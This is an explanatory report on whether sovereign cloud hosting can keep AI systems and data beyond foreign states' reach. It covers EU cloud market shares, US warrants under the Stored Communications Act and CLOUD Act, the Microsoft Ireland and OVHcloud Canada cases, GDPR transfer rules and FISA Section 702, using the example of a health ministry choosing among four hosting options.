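# Can sovereign hosting keep AI systems and data out of reach of foreign states?

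## What sovereign hosting is and what it is meant to prevent

Sovereign hosting means running data and computer systems, including AI systems, in a way meant to stop foreign states from reading them, copying them or having them switched off. The idea grew up with cloud computing, in which organisations rent storage and processing power over a network from companies that own very large data centres. The biggest are American, followed by a few Chinese firms. A hospital in Lyon or a tax office in Warsaw may therefore rely on a supplier that another country's courts, intelligence services and trade officials can give orders to.

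The word "sovereign" has no settled meaning in law or industry. Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026), an American law firm's guide to EU rules, calls "sovereign cloud" a buzzword with no legal definition. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI market to governments as sovereign. It finds that these products often change how a country depends on the companies without ending that dependence. Smaller firms outside the United States mostly build on foreign technology too.

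### Why governments want it

Much of the European anxiety comes from European providers' small share of their own cloud market. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), they held 29% of it in 2017 and have held about 15% since 2022. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 70%, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a regulation proposed in June 2026, is based on nearly the same figures, with EU providers at 15% and the three American companies at over 70%.

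These are shares of revenue, so they are only a rough guide to exposure. They don't measure how much of the data is sensitive, and they may understate dependence on American providers, since some European providers earn part of their revenue by partnering with them.

The European Commission sorts the dangers into misuse (remote control, sabotage), access to information (espionage, technology leaks) and dependency, which could let another state apply pressure through embargoes, sanctions or supplier lock-in. Dependency has lately received the most political attention. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, told reporters, "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026).

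Besides improving security, the Commission wants European providers to reach 30% of the cloud market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while critics, most of them from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The Commission may sincerely want both security and market share, but moving contracts to European firms does not automatically keep foreign states from reaching the data, so each safeguard should be judged by what it prevents.

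### Location, access and legal power

People often confuse the questions of where the data is stored, who can read it, and who can be ordered to hand it over or stop the service.

Data residency is the physical location of data, such as a server in Frankfurt, and it is what many "keep it in Europe" promises are about. EU law has no general rule that data must stay in the Union, as Orrick explains, but health records can be an exception. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation, lets member states require that health data be stored and processed in the EU, unless the Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Location matters because the state where the machines stand can send police to the site. But keeping data in the home country is not always safest. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine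 Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) describes how Ukraine, under physical and cyber attack after the 2022 invasion, changed its rules so that government data could move to cloud facilities abroad.

Who can read the data depends on who holds administrator rights and encryption keys. An engineer on another continent may be able to log in to a server in Frankfurt to repair it, in which case a foreign state could get the data without physical access to the server. Meinhardt and colleagues report that customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud can keep their keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access, which leaves the stored data unreadable to Microsoft.

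Legal power over data mostly follows the company that holds it, even when that company is European. A court in Ontario ordered the French provider OVHcloud to give Canadian police data stored on servers in Europe. The law firm Orrick cites the case as proof that neither the provider's origin nor the server's location fully protects data. *Deconstructing and achieving digital sovereignty for Europe* (2026), from the law firm Clifford Chance, similarly warns that a European company with operations in the United States may receive an order under the CLOUD Act, the 2018 US law on data that providers hold abroad.

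The same system can be protected in one respect and exposed in another. A public body could keep its files in Frankfurt and hold the only keys, yet lose the service overnight if the provider's home government forbade the provider to serve it. Another could host everything with a domestic company that no foreign government can instruct, yet leave its files open to any administrator whom a foreign intelligence service recruits.

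### Reading, copying and withdrawal of service

Foreign reach takes three forms, and they do different kinds of harm.

Reading means seeing the content, whether or not the reader keeps a copy. An administrator who opens a patient's file has read it, and so has anyone who watches questions as an AI system processes them.

Copying gives the foreign state a version of its own. The usual legal route is compelled disclosure, an order that makes a company hand over data, but theft has the same result. Nobody can reliably recall a copy. With an AI system, the state may copy the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has those can run the model elsewhere.

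Withdrawal of service means cutting the customer off from a service, its updates or its licences. It could be sudden, as the popular name "kill switch" suggests, but a slower version is at least as plausible, in which the machines keep running while security updates stop and licences lapse. The European Commission accordingly writes of "degradation" as well as disruption. Microsoft and Amazon have both committed to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read such pledges, together with promises of compensation for unlawful disclosure, as an implicit admission that the companies remain exposed to US law.

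A remedy for one form may not help against another, and may even make it worse. Encryption can make a copied database unreadable, but it does not keep a service running. A standby system at a second provider keeps the service running but adds a second place from which data can leak. Tampering, which the Commission includes under misuse, does not fit neatly into any of the three forms, though the administrator access that allows it will often also allow reading the data.

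### Four ways to host, and one ministry that must choose

The health ministry of an EU country might want an AI assistant for its hospital doctors. A doctor types a question, the system searches the patient's files, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Running a trained model to get an output is called inference. The ministry has to protect the files, the questions and answers, and possibly the model, and make sure doctors can keep using the assistant. It can choose any of four arrangements.

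A foreign provider's local region is its ordinary cloud service, run from data centres in the customer's country or elsewhere in the EU. Leo Marchandon reports for Reuters that in 2019 the French government chose one such service, Microsoft Azure, to host its national health data, without holding a competitive tender. The data protection authority then refused to approve a permanent transfer of the full dataset, citing the reach of US law beyond US borders. Providers now sell additions to such regions, including commitments to keep data in the EU and hardware that protects it during processing. Meinhardt and colleagues treat these "sovereignty controls" as a distinct product, but this report counts regions that have them as local regions because the foreign company still owns and operates the whole underlying cloud.

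A foreign provider can set up a separate cloud run by a local subsidiary. Amazon has done this with its European Sovereign Cloud, which serves only Europe and is isolated from Amazon's global infrastructure. The ministry would have a European contract and European staff running the service, but the parent company would be in Seattle.

With a licensed local operator the ownership changes as well, because a locally owned company runs the foreign provider's technology under licence. Delos Cloud, owned by the German software company SAP, exists to run Microsoft's cloud technology for the German public sector. Clifford Chance presents Microsoft's arrangement with Delos as a way to keep services going if sanctions restricted cloud services in Europe. The operator still needs software updates from Microsoft, which it does not control.

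In fully local hosting, a local provider or the customer runs the service, so no foreign company controls it. France is moving its health data to this arrangement. On 23 April 2026 the Plateforme des données de santé (2026), the public body that runs the national health data platform, announced that it had chosen Scaleway, a French cloud provider, and expected to manage its own copy of the main database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. According to the announcement, the selection took two and a half months and involved more than 350 technical requirements. Every bidder's offer covered only part of what the platform needed, and some security options still had to be built with Scaleway. The platform had been studying how to leave its first host since November 2019, more than six years earlier.

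The value of partly sovereign arrangements is disputed. Clifford Chance argues that sovereignty comes in degrees, and that customers can get as much of it as they need by layering contracts, local infrastructure and technical controls over foreign technology. This argument suits American providers, but it has some force because there is no wholly European supply of chips, software and models. The European Commission holds that the tailored versions providers have launched don't solve the central problem, because foreign laws still apply and someone abroad could still disrupt the service. The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of foreign reach in mind. Technical controls are most effective at preventing foreign states from reading data, while the Commission is mostly concerned about foreign orders to providers and interruptions to the service.

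### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

The European market shares cover one region and count revenue. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked more widely at which countries' companies run the computing capacity that states build on their own soil. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and used Google and industry databases when it gave no clear answer. People checked every entry. The resulting list, which deliberately excludes the United States, contains 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

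The count is of operators, not shareholders. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it had only lent money or sold hardware. They based each company's nationality on the location of its headquarters. They began with a list of well-known cloud companies, labelled them operators by default, and then reviewed each case.

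| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic company (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies thus run fewer than one in five projects, but their projects are larger and account for nearly half the investment. Investment is a proxy for computing capacity here, since few projects publish how many chips they have. Excluding investment with no known operator raises the American share to about 75%. Richardson and colleagues also found US-designed AI chips in every AI project for which they had chip information, including those with no American operator.

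The gap in the data is large and could move the result either way, since the unidentified operators may be mostly local firms or mostly American ones not yet announced. The search question may also have skewed the sample, because it asked about partnerships with large companies, which are the projects most likely to make the news. The headline figure of about 53% for foreign-operated investment looks too high. It adds the American and Chinese shares together, but most of the Chinese share belongs to Chinese firms working inside China. Without those, the foreign share is nearer 49%. These problems don't change the finding that matters to the health ministry, which is that domestic companies were confirmed as operators of only 11% of the investment, so a data centre on national soil is weak evidence of national control.

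The paper's initial estimate is that the US government has some legal authority over roughly 76% of the world's computing capacity. About 54% of capacity is in the United States, by a Synergy estimate, and if American firms run 48% of the remaining 46%, the total is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 0.76. The same calculation for AI data centres gives 80%. Both figures depend on the proxy and on the gap in the data.

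### Claiming jurisdiction and having control

"Legal hold" in that calculation means a basis for claiming jurisdiction, the authority to make rules and apply them to someone. International law recognises several such bases. The territorial principle lets a state regulate conduct that happens on its soil or has substantial effects there, so Germany can claim jurisdiction over any data centre in Frankfurt. The nationality principle covers a state's own people and companies wherever they act, so the United States can make demands of Amazon or Microsoft about a server in Germany. The protective principle covers conduct abroad, even by foreigners, that threatens the state's security or other vital interests. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China, among others, rely on nationality and protection in laws that require their companies to answer government requests for data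 wherever it is stored.

Several states can hold valid claims over the same machine, but a claim alone does not give a state access to the data on it. According to Richardson and colleagues, actual control depends on the state's power to enforce its order, the company's willingness to cooperate, and any agreements between the governments involved.

If the ministry picks a foreign provider's local cloud region, its own government can claim jurisdiction because the data is on its territory, and the provider's government can claim it because of the provider's nationality. The United States can easily penalise an American provider that refuses its order, because the provider has its headquarters, executives and much of its money there. The ministry's government has less power over the company as a whole, but it can inspect the data centre, and European regulators can fine the provider for a disclosure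 that breaks EU law. The provider may then face punishment by one state if it hands over the files and by the other if it withholds them.

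## Court orders that reach data stored abroad

American investigators who want a suspect's emails or cloud files serve a warrant on the company that holds them. The company's staff copy the data, so investigators rarely need to search a building. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs these warrants. It bars providers from disclosing their customers' communications, and the main exception for investigators is section 2703 of title 18 of the U.S. Code.

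### How a US warrant works

Before going to a judge, investigators can require the provider to preserve a copy of the account for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. To get a warrant, an agent or prosecutor swears to the facts before a judge, usually a federal magistrate judge, though state police can go to their own courts. The judge must find probable cause, meaning good reason, based on specific facts, to believe that someone committed a crime and that the account holds evidence of it. The warrant must identify the account and describe the material sought. Only the government argues at this stage, so neither the customer nor the country where the data is stored is represented.

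The agent then sends the warrant to the provider, whose staff can carry it out without an officer present. The customer may not be told, because investigators with a warrant don't have to notify the customer and a court can forbid the provider to do so. The Act also bars lawsuits against a provider for complying, but an American statute cannot stop a European court from hearing one.

The legal requirements are lower for data other than content. A subpoena, which prosecutors can often issue without a judge, is enough for a customer's name, address, session times and payment details. For most other records, such as who wrote to whom, investigators need a court order and must show reasonable grounds to think the records matter to a criminal investigation. The Act still allows a subpoena for some stored content if investigators tell the customer first, but the Justice Department has generally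 used warrants for content since a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution protects stored emails.

The Act covers companies that carry messages and companies that store or process data for the public, and a large cloud provider does both. A hosted AI assistant stores and processes what its users type, so it probably falls under the Act too. If it did not, prosecutors could still use an ordinary grand jury subpoena, which can also reach records held abroad. In the 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, more than $1.8 million over its delay in producing records from its Caribbean branches. The policy paper *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* cites the case as a precedent.

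Clifford Chance warned that the CLOUD Act can also apply to providers that are not American. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, a page where Amazon's cloud business makes its case to customers, states that the act covers providers that operate or have a legal presence in the United States.

Under the US CLOUD Act, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", a phrase the Act does not define. Courts take its meaning from older rules about evidence in lawsuits. Possession and custody cover data on the provider's own machines, even if the data belongs to someone else. Control is wider and covers any record the company has the legal right to obtain. Some courts also count records it has the practical ability to get. On either reading, a company in Seattle controls a file in Frankfurt if its own staff can retrieve it in the ordinary course of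 their work. Whether a parent company controls data held by a legally separate subsidiary is less clear and depends on how the two companies are set up.

The provider can resist in some ways. It can ask investigators to narrow the request or go to the customer instead, and it can ask the court to quash (cancel) the warrant because of a legal defect or a conflict with foreign law. If it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt and fine it until it does.

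### The Microsoft Ireland case

For several years it was unclear whether such a warrant could reach a server abroad. In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the messages were in Dublin, because Microsoft assigned accounts to data centres by the country users gave when they signed up. It asked the court to quash the part of the warrant that covered the Dublin data.

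Microsoft's compliance team could easily have fetched the messages, using a program to find an account's data and copy it remotely, whether it was in the United States or elsewhere. The two sides disagreed about where the search would take place. The magistrate judge ruled for the government in April 2014, reasoning that a warrant under the Act works partly like a subpoena. In the judge's view, officials search nothing abroad, because the company gathers records it already controls and officials look at them only after they arrive in the United States. The district court upheld the ruling and held Microsoft in contempt, which both sides accepted so that Microsoft could appeal.

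A federal appeals court reversed the decision in July 2016. Judge Susan Carney wrote in *Microsoft v. U.S.* that American statutes are presumed to apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and she found nothing in the 1986 Act to rebut that presumption. She read the Act as meant to protect the privacy of stored messages, and reasoned that the intrusion on that privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize them. In January 2017 the full court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place.

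Judges elsewhere refused to follow Carney's ruling when Google raised the same defence. Google's systems moved data between countries automatically, so under her reading a warrant's reach could depend on where a program had stored a file that day. The government took the Microsoft case to the Supreme Court. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2017), Wall, Blanco and colleagues argued that the warrant required Microsoft to disclose, inside the United States, messages that it controlled and had merely chosen to keep abroad.

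The Supreme Court heard arguments in February 2018 but never decided the question. Congress passed the CLOUD Act on 23 March, the government obtained a new warrant under it, and on 17 April the Court dismissed the original dispute as moot. Storage in Dublin had kept the messages from investigators for more than four years, but that protection depended on a gap in a 1986 statute, which Congress could close at any time.

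### The CLOUD Act rule and its narrow exception

Through the CLOUD Act, Congress added section 2713, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, to Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose the communications and customer records in its possession, custody or control, whether they are inside or outside the United States. Where the data is stored therefore has no effect on whether a warrant is valid. The Act did not change the standard for getting a warrant, and it gave police no new power to make providers decrypt data.

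The same law lets a provider object when a warrant for content conflicts with foreign law. Under section 2703(h), the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" (a category that includes citizens and permanent residents) and does not live in the United States. It must also reasonably believe that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the laws of a "qualifying foreign government". It must file within 14 days of receiving the warrant, unless the government or the court agrees to an extension.

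Even if the provider meets those conditions, the court may cancel or change the warrant only if it finds that disclosure would break the foreign law, that the customer is foreign and lives abroad, and that the interests of justice favour the change. To decide the last point, the judge considers the interests of the American investigation and of the foreign government, the penalties the provider faces, the customer's links to the United States, the importance of the evidence, and whether investigators could get it in time by a less damaging route. While the court decides, the provider must preserve the data but normally does not have to hand it over.

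Most governments do not qualify, because a "qualifying" government must have an executive agreement with the United States in force under the CLOUD Act and give providers similar rights to object. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, covering the second half of 2025, lists no others and describes Canada and the EU as being in announced negotiations. The EU talks opened in 2019, stalled while the EU finished its own law on electronic evidence, and resumed in 2023. Until they produce an agreement, a provider cannot use this motion to argue that a warrant would make it break EU, French or German law.

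The agreements also let the partner country's police send orders straight to American companies, without going through the US Justice Department and an American court. These provisions take up most of the agreements' text and probably account for most of their use. Microsoft received between 500 and 999 orders for content from Britain under the UK agreement in the first half of 2025. An EU agreement would therefore give providers a statutory right to raise conflicts with EU law, but it would also make it much easier for European police to get data from American companies.

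Without an agreement, a provider can still appeal to comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws, because the CLOUD Act left that doctrine in place. The judge weighs much the same factors as under an agreement, but there is no deadline and no guarantee that disclosure will be delayed. The Supreme Court said in 1987 that a foreign statute forbidding disclosure does not take away an American court's power to order it.

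### European law on the other side

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court's judgment or foreign authority's decision requiring a company to hand over personal data can be recognised or enforced in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Police using such a treaty ask the other country's government for help, and a judge there orders the disclosure. An American warrant served directly on the provider bypasses that process.

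Article 48 leaves the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad in place, although it is often described as a ban. A provider might argue that a transfer is necessary for an important public interest. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, reads these grounds narrowly. In guidelines completed in 2025, it took the position that a foreign order is not in itself a lawful reason to transfer data, and that the provider needs both a legal basis for the disclosure and a separate ground for the transfer. A company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

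Article 32 of the Data Act, an EU regulation that has applied since September 2025, covers non-personal data held in the EU. Cloud providers must take technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. But even without a treaty, a provider may comply with a foreign order if that country's system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, lets a court review the provider's objection, and allows that court to take account of interests that EU law protects. A probable-cause warrant for one named account might well meet these conditions, and the provider would then hand over the minimum amount of data permissible. It must tell the customer first unless secrecy is needed to protect a criminal investigation.

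The health ministry's patient files are personal data, so Article 48 applies to them. Article 32 would matter more for the model weights and technical records that don't identify anyone.

A provider that gets a warrant for a European patient's file can therefore comply and risk a GDPR fine, or refuse and risk being held in contempt. It can ask investigators to use the treaty, but the CLOUD Act does not require them to. An American judge will know about a refusal and can impose daily fines at once, while a European regulator may never learn of a disclosure that an American court has ordered the provider to keep secret. This difference in risk probably pushes even a company that takes European law seriously towards complying with the warrant.

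### How often it happens

Microsoft publishes the most useful figures. Since 2024, its half-yearly summaries have included the number of foreign "enterprise" customers affected. Enterprise customers are companies, public bodies and schools that buy more than 50 seats of a service such as Microsoft 365 or subscribe to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Microsoft's reports | Enterprise requests from police worldwide | Non-US enterprise customers whose content abroad went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or EFTA |
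|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Jan–Jun 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft, Jul–Dec 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft, Jan–Jun 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft, Jul–Dec 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

That makes 14 customers in two years, two of them in Europe, including a contractor to the US government. None of the disclosures in the second half of 2025 involved content that a customer kept in Azure, the kind of service the ministry would use to run its assistant. AWS reports that it has disclosed no enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began counting in 2020. The Canadian law firm Osler's *La souveraineté des données au vu du CLOUD Act* also concludes from the big providers' reports that such disclosures are very rare, but notes that the reports generally don't show how much of the data was in Canada.

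Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* gives disclosures of foreign enterprise content as 0.008% of the demands the company has received each year. That figure mostly reflects how often police ask about private individuals, since well over 99% of those demands concern consumer accounts. Compared with the 697 enterprise requests in the table, 14 customers is about 2%. In late 2025, American law enforcement obtained enterprise content in 31 cases, three of which involved a foreign customer with data abroad.

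The enterprise figures also leave out a good deal. A medical practice with ten Microsoft 365 accounts and no Azure subscription falls into the consumer statistics, where Microsoft counted 115 American warrants in late 2025 for content stored outside the United States. The cross-border count covers only content, not subscriber details or connection logs. It also covers only non-US customers, so it would presumably miss an American company's European branch. It counts customers, not the people whose messages were in the material. If Microsoft persuades the police to go to the customer, and the customer hands the data over, the case counts as a successful redirection.

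Intelligence orders are the largest omission from these counts. Microsoft reports them separately and only in broad bands. For the first half of 2025, it reported that orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts. These may be consumer or enterprise accounts anywhere in the world, so the figure can't be compared directly with the three customers. But the low counts cover criminal investigations, so they offer little reassurance to a ministry worried about foreign intelligence services.

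### Is the risk overstated?

Cloud companies argue that US power to demand data stored abroad is limited. AWS says that a judge must approve each warrant for content, that the warrant must target specific evidence of a crime, and that Justice Department policy adds restrictions. Since 2017 the department has advised prosecutors to approach a business directly before going to its cloud provider. Since May 2023 prosecutors who know that the evidence is abroad have needed approval from the department's international office before seeking an order. Microsoft adds that the CLOUD Act does not permit economic espionage.

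American police would probably not be able to use the CLOUD Act to browse a foreign health service's database, because a warrant for the records of every patient in France would fail for lack of probable cause. A request for one doctor's account in a fraud or drug case is far more plausible, and it would expose the patients that doctor had asked about.

It is a weaker answer to the question of who decides. The judge applies American standards and need not consider European law when issuing the warrant. The Justice Department can withdraw its own policies, which do not bind state prosecutors. Judicial approval also covers less than the companies' summary suggests, since some kinds of records don't require it. Oracle's (2026) report on law enforcement requests includes administrative subpoenas, which agencies issue without a judge's prior approval. The disclosure counts show that prosecutors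 have rarely wanted foreign business content so far, but that could change without any change in the law.

In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French public bodies' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said no such transfer had ever happened. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* cites press coverage of the testimony. Both statements are probably accurate. The lack of a guarantee matters more to a ministry that needs to rule out disclosure than to one that only needs disclosure to be unlikely.

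AI companies receive these demands as well. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has published four reports on government requests for user data and promises to notify affected users unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. If a ministry sent doctors' questions to such a company, the company would also hold that data.

### Canada's order to OVHcloud

A court outside the United States has used the same kind of power against a European provider. On 19 April 2024, an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud's French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to produce information about customers linked to four internet addresses. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted the information for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. The police asked for subscriber details and metadata (data about communications), but not the content of any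 messages. Accounts that describe Canada seizing European cloud data tend to omit this limit.

The Canadian subsidiary runs data centres but has no technical access to the parent's data in Europe, according to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court* (2025). The parent has no physical presence in Canada. Judge Heather Perkins-McVey nevertheless upheld the order against both companies on 25 September 2025. She found that the parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group operates data centres there and its website presents it as one global business. She also found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had helped police get data from abroad before.

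French law forbade the disclosure. A 1968 statute, often called the blocking statute, prohibits people from giving foreign authorities certain sensitive information, or evidence for foreign proceedings, outside treaty channels. The penalties are six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company, according to the French government's written answer to a member of parliament, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud* (Assemblée nationale, 2026). The economy ministry warned in two letters that direct disclosure would be illegal, and the justice ministry offered to speed up a treaty request. Perkins-McVey accepted that the law applied but gave it little weight, because France rarely enforces it and she saw no real risk of prosecution. She also held that police may choose between a treaty request and a domestic order.

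A Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands criticises the ruling in the blog post *What digital sovereignty?* (2025). The "virtual presence" idea comes from a 2018 case about Craigslist, an American classified-advertising site, which had told police it would comply if they obtained an order, whereas OVHcloud had refused from the start. The lawyer also argues that a subsidiary doesn't control its parent, and that past help to the police shows cooperation rather than control. If courts treat such help as evidence of control, foreign companies' subsidiaries have a reason to stop helping.

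I think the first objection is more damaging, because the agreement to comply in the Craigslist case meant that the question of jurisdiction had almost no practical effect.

 

Prosecutors have a practical argument that treaty requests are slow and that a company selling hosting in Canada should answer to Canadian courts. In this case, though, a treaty request would probably have been quicker than the court order, because OVHcloud had preserved the data and French authorities had indicated that they could process a request within weeks. OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July, more than two years after the original order, that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply and with obstruction of justice. The companies are contesting the charges.

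Canada may now have a reason to limit its use of orders for data stored abroad. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) examines the terms on which Canadian companies could compete for sensitive EU cloud contracts and imagines how Canadians would react if Washington had set them. One condition is that Canadian police and security agencies not use powers over cloud providers that conflict with the EU's rules on government access. A state that wants its cloud companies to sell abroad may have to limit what it can order them to do.

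### What European states can order

European police have similar powers. According to a 2024 US Justice Department filing cited by AWS, Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain can require companies to produce data stored abroad. Britain has had a statute for overseas production orders since 2019. In 2015, Belgium's highest court upheld a fine against Yahoo for withholding user details. The court held that Yahoo had to comply, even without an office in Belgium, because it took an active part in the Belgian market. France objected to similar reasoning in the OVHcloud case.

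Since August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also allowed a judge or prosecutor in one member state to send a production order directly to a provider's representative in another, wherever the data is stored. The provider must normally respond within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't comply. Only a judge can issue or approve an order for content, and in most cases the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities where the representative is based are usually notified of these orders and can refuse them on limited grounds.

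The regulation differs from the American rules in two ways. A provider can raise a conflict with the law of any non-EU country, whether or not that country has an agreement with the EU, and a court then weighs the competing interests. When a provider hosts data for a public authority, only the authority's own member state can issue the order, so a Polish prosecutor could not order a French ministry's cloud provider to hand over the ministry's files. The Stored Communications Act has no such exemption for foreign public bodies.

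### The ministry's four options

If the health ministry uses a foreign provider's local region, an American warrant can reach any data the provider stores and can retrieve, including patient files and saved questions and answers. The ministry might not be told. Microsoft promises to challenge any government's demand for another country's public-sector data. That promise is useful, but a court would decide the outcome. The ministry can reduce the exposure by holding its own encryption keys and by having the provider delete questions and answers once the doctor has them, because a warrant for stored data covers only what the provider still has.

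If a foreign provider hosts data through a local subsidiary, the warrant would go to the parent, and the result would depend on whether the parent controls the subsidiary's data. Using a licensed local operator makes the data harder to reach through the American company, which may have nothing to produce if it only supplies software. But the operator may have its own ties to the United States. SAP, which owns Delos Cloud, has large operations there, so an American court could ask whether SAP controls the data Delos holds.

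Fully local hosting protects best against this route if the host has no business in the United States, because an American court then cannot effectively punish the host for refusing. OVHcloud is French-owned but still faces charges in Canada, so the ministry would need to ask where a provider sells its services as well as who owns it. American investigators could still send a treaty request, but a judge in the ministry's own country would decide whether they got the file.

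## Intelligence orders and secret demands

To issue a criminal warrant for data held by a cloud company, a judge must find reason to believe that a particular account holds evidence of a crime. American intelligence agencies can get data from the same companies without such a finding. Their main tool is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel American companies to help.

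Congress passed FISA in 1978 to control spying inside the United States. For most of the next thirty years, the government had to persuade a special court that each target was a foreign power or its agent. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes how that changed. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration collected communications without the court's approval. After this became public in 2005, the administration asked the court to authorise the practice. In January 2007 the court let the government choose the targets, but in May it took back that power. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress sided with it, first in a temporary law and then, in July 2008, in Section 702.

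### How Section 702 works

Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves surveillance rules for up to a year at a time. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sign certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want and the procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching the data collected. The court checks these against the statute and the Constitution, and considers how well the agencies followed earlier procedures.

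The National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI then choose the targets themselves. According to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the target must not be a "U.S. person", and the agency must reasonably believe that the target is abroad and expect the target to have, receive or communicate foreign intelligence. Analysts enter a "selector", such as the target's email address or phone number, and record their reasons. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices, but no judge approves them individually. The government sends the company a directive requiring it to help collect the communications.

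The target need not have done anything wrong, because foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of American foreign affairs. The court has approved certifications on terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, the drug trade, and foreign governments and related entities. The health ministry from the earlier examples is part of a foreign government, so an official who negotiates medicine prices would fit the last category far more easily than a patient would.

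Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, so an agency could not lawfully use it to order a copy of a whole national patient database. An agency could more plausibly use it to obtain one official's emails, or the questions that official had typed into an AI assistant. It is unclear whether an assistant account can serve as a selector, the identifier used to target a person's communications, because the government has published only examples of selectors.

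The court's published objections often concern Americans. In February 2025 it refused the first application for a drug-trade certification because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not state the stricter standard for information about U.S. persons. It approved an amended version in April. A 2022 executive order on privacy safeguards gives foreigners some protection, and European courts and regulators have had to judge how much.

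ODNI estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up a fifth from 291,824 in 2024. Court orders based on probable cause covered about 606 targets in 2025. A "target" can be a person, a group or a foreign power, so the 349,823 figure is not a count of people or accounts. It also excludes people who only wrote to a target.

### PRISM

The public learned how the collection worked in June 2013, when the Guardian and the Washington Post published NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had copied. The documents described PRISM, a programme for collecting data from nine American internet services, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and Apple. One slide referred to collection "directly from the servers", and many readers concluded that the NSA had unrestricted access to the companies' servers, which the companies denied.

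In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified material, described two ways the US government collects internet communications. In PRISM, the government sends a company a selector, such as an email address, and the company hands over the communications sent to or from that selector. In upstream collection, the government compels the operators of major internet cables to help pick out communications in transit. A 2011 court opinion put the total from both methods at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about nine-tenths of them from PRISM.

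The Board's account is better supported than the popular reading of the slide, but it gives a foreign customer only limited reassurance. The company retrieves the data itself, so a locked data centre and a loyal local security team don't prevent access.

Storing data in Europe might hinder collection under Section 702, since official descriptions say this collection takes place inside the United States. No published ruling settles whether a Section 702 directive can make an American company retrieve data stored in Europe. Stephen Vladeck, an American law professor, advised German data protection authorities in 2021 that the law could apply to such data. Even if he is wrong, European storage would protect only data that stays in Europe, and support work or backups can create copies elsewhere.

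### Which companies the government can order

The original definition of a covered provider included telephone companies, email and messaging services, and businesses that store or process data for the public. It therefore covered large cloud providers, and probably also American companies that sell AI assistants to the public.

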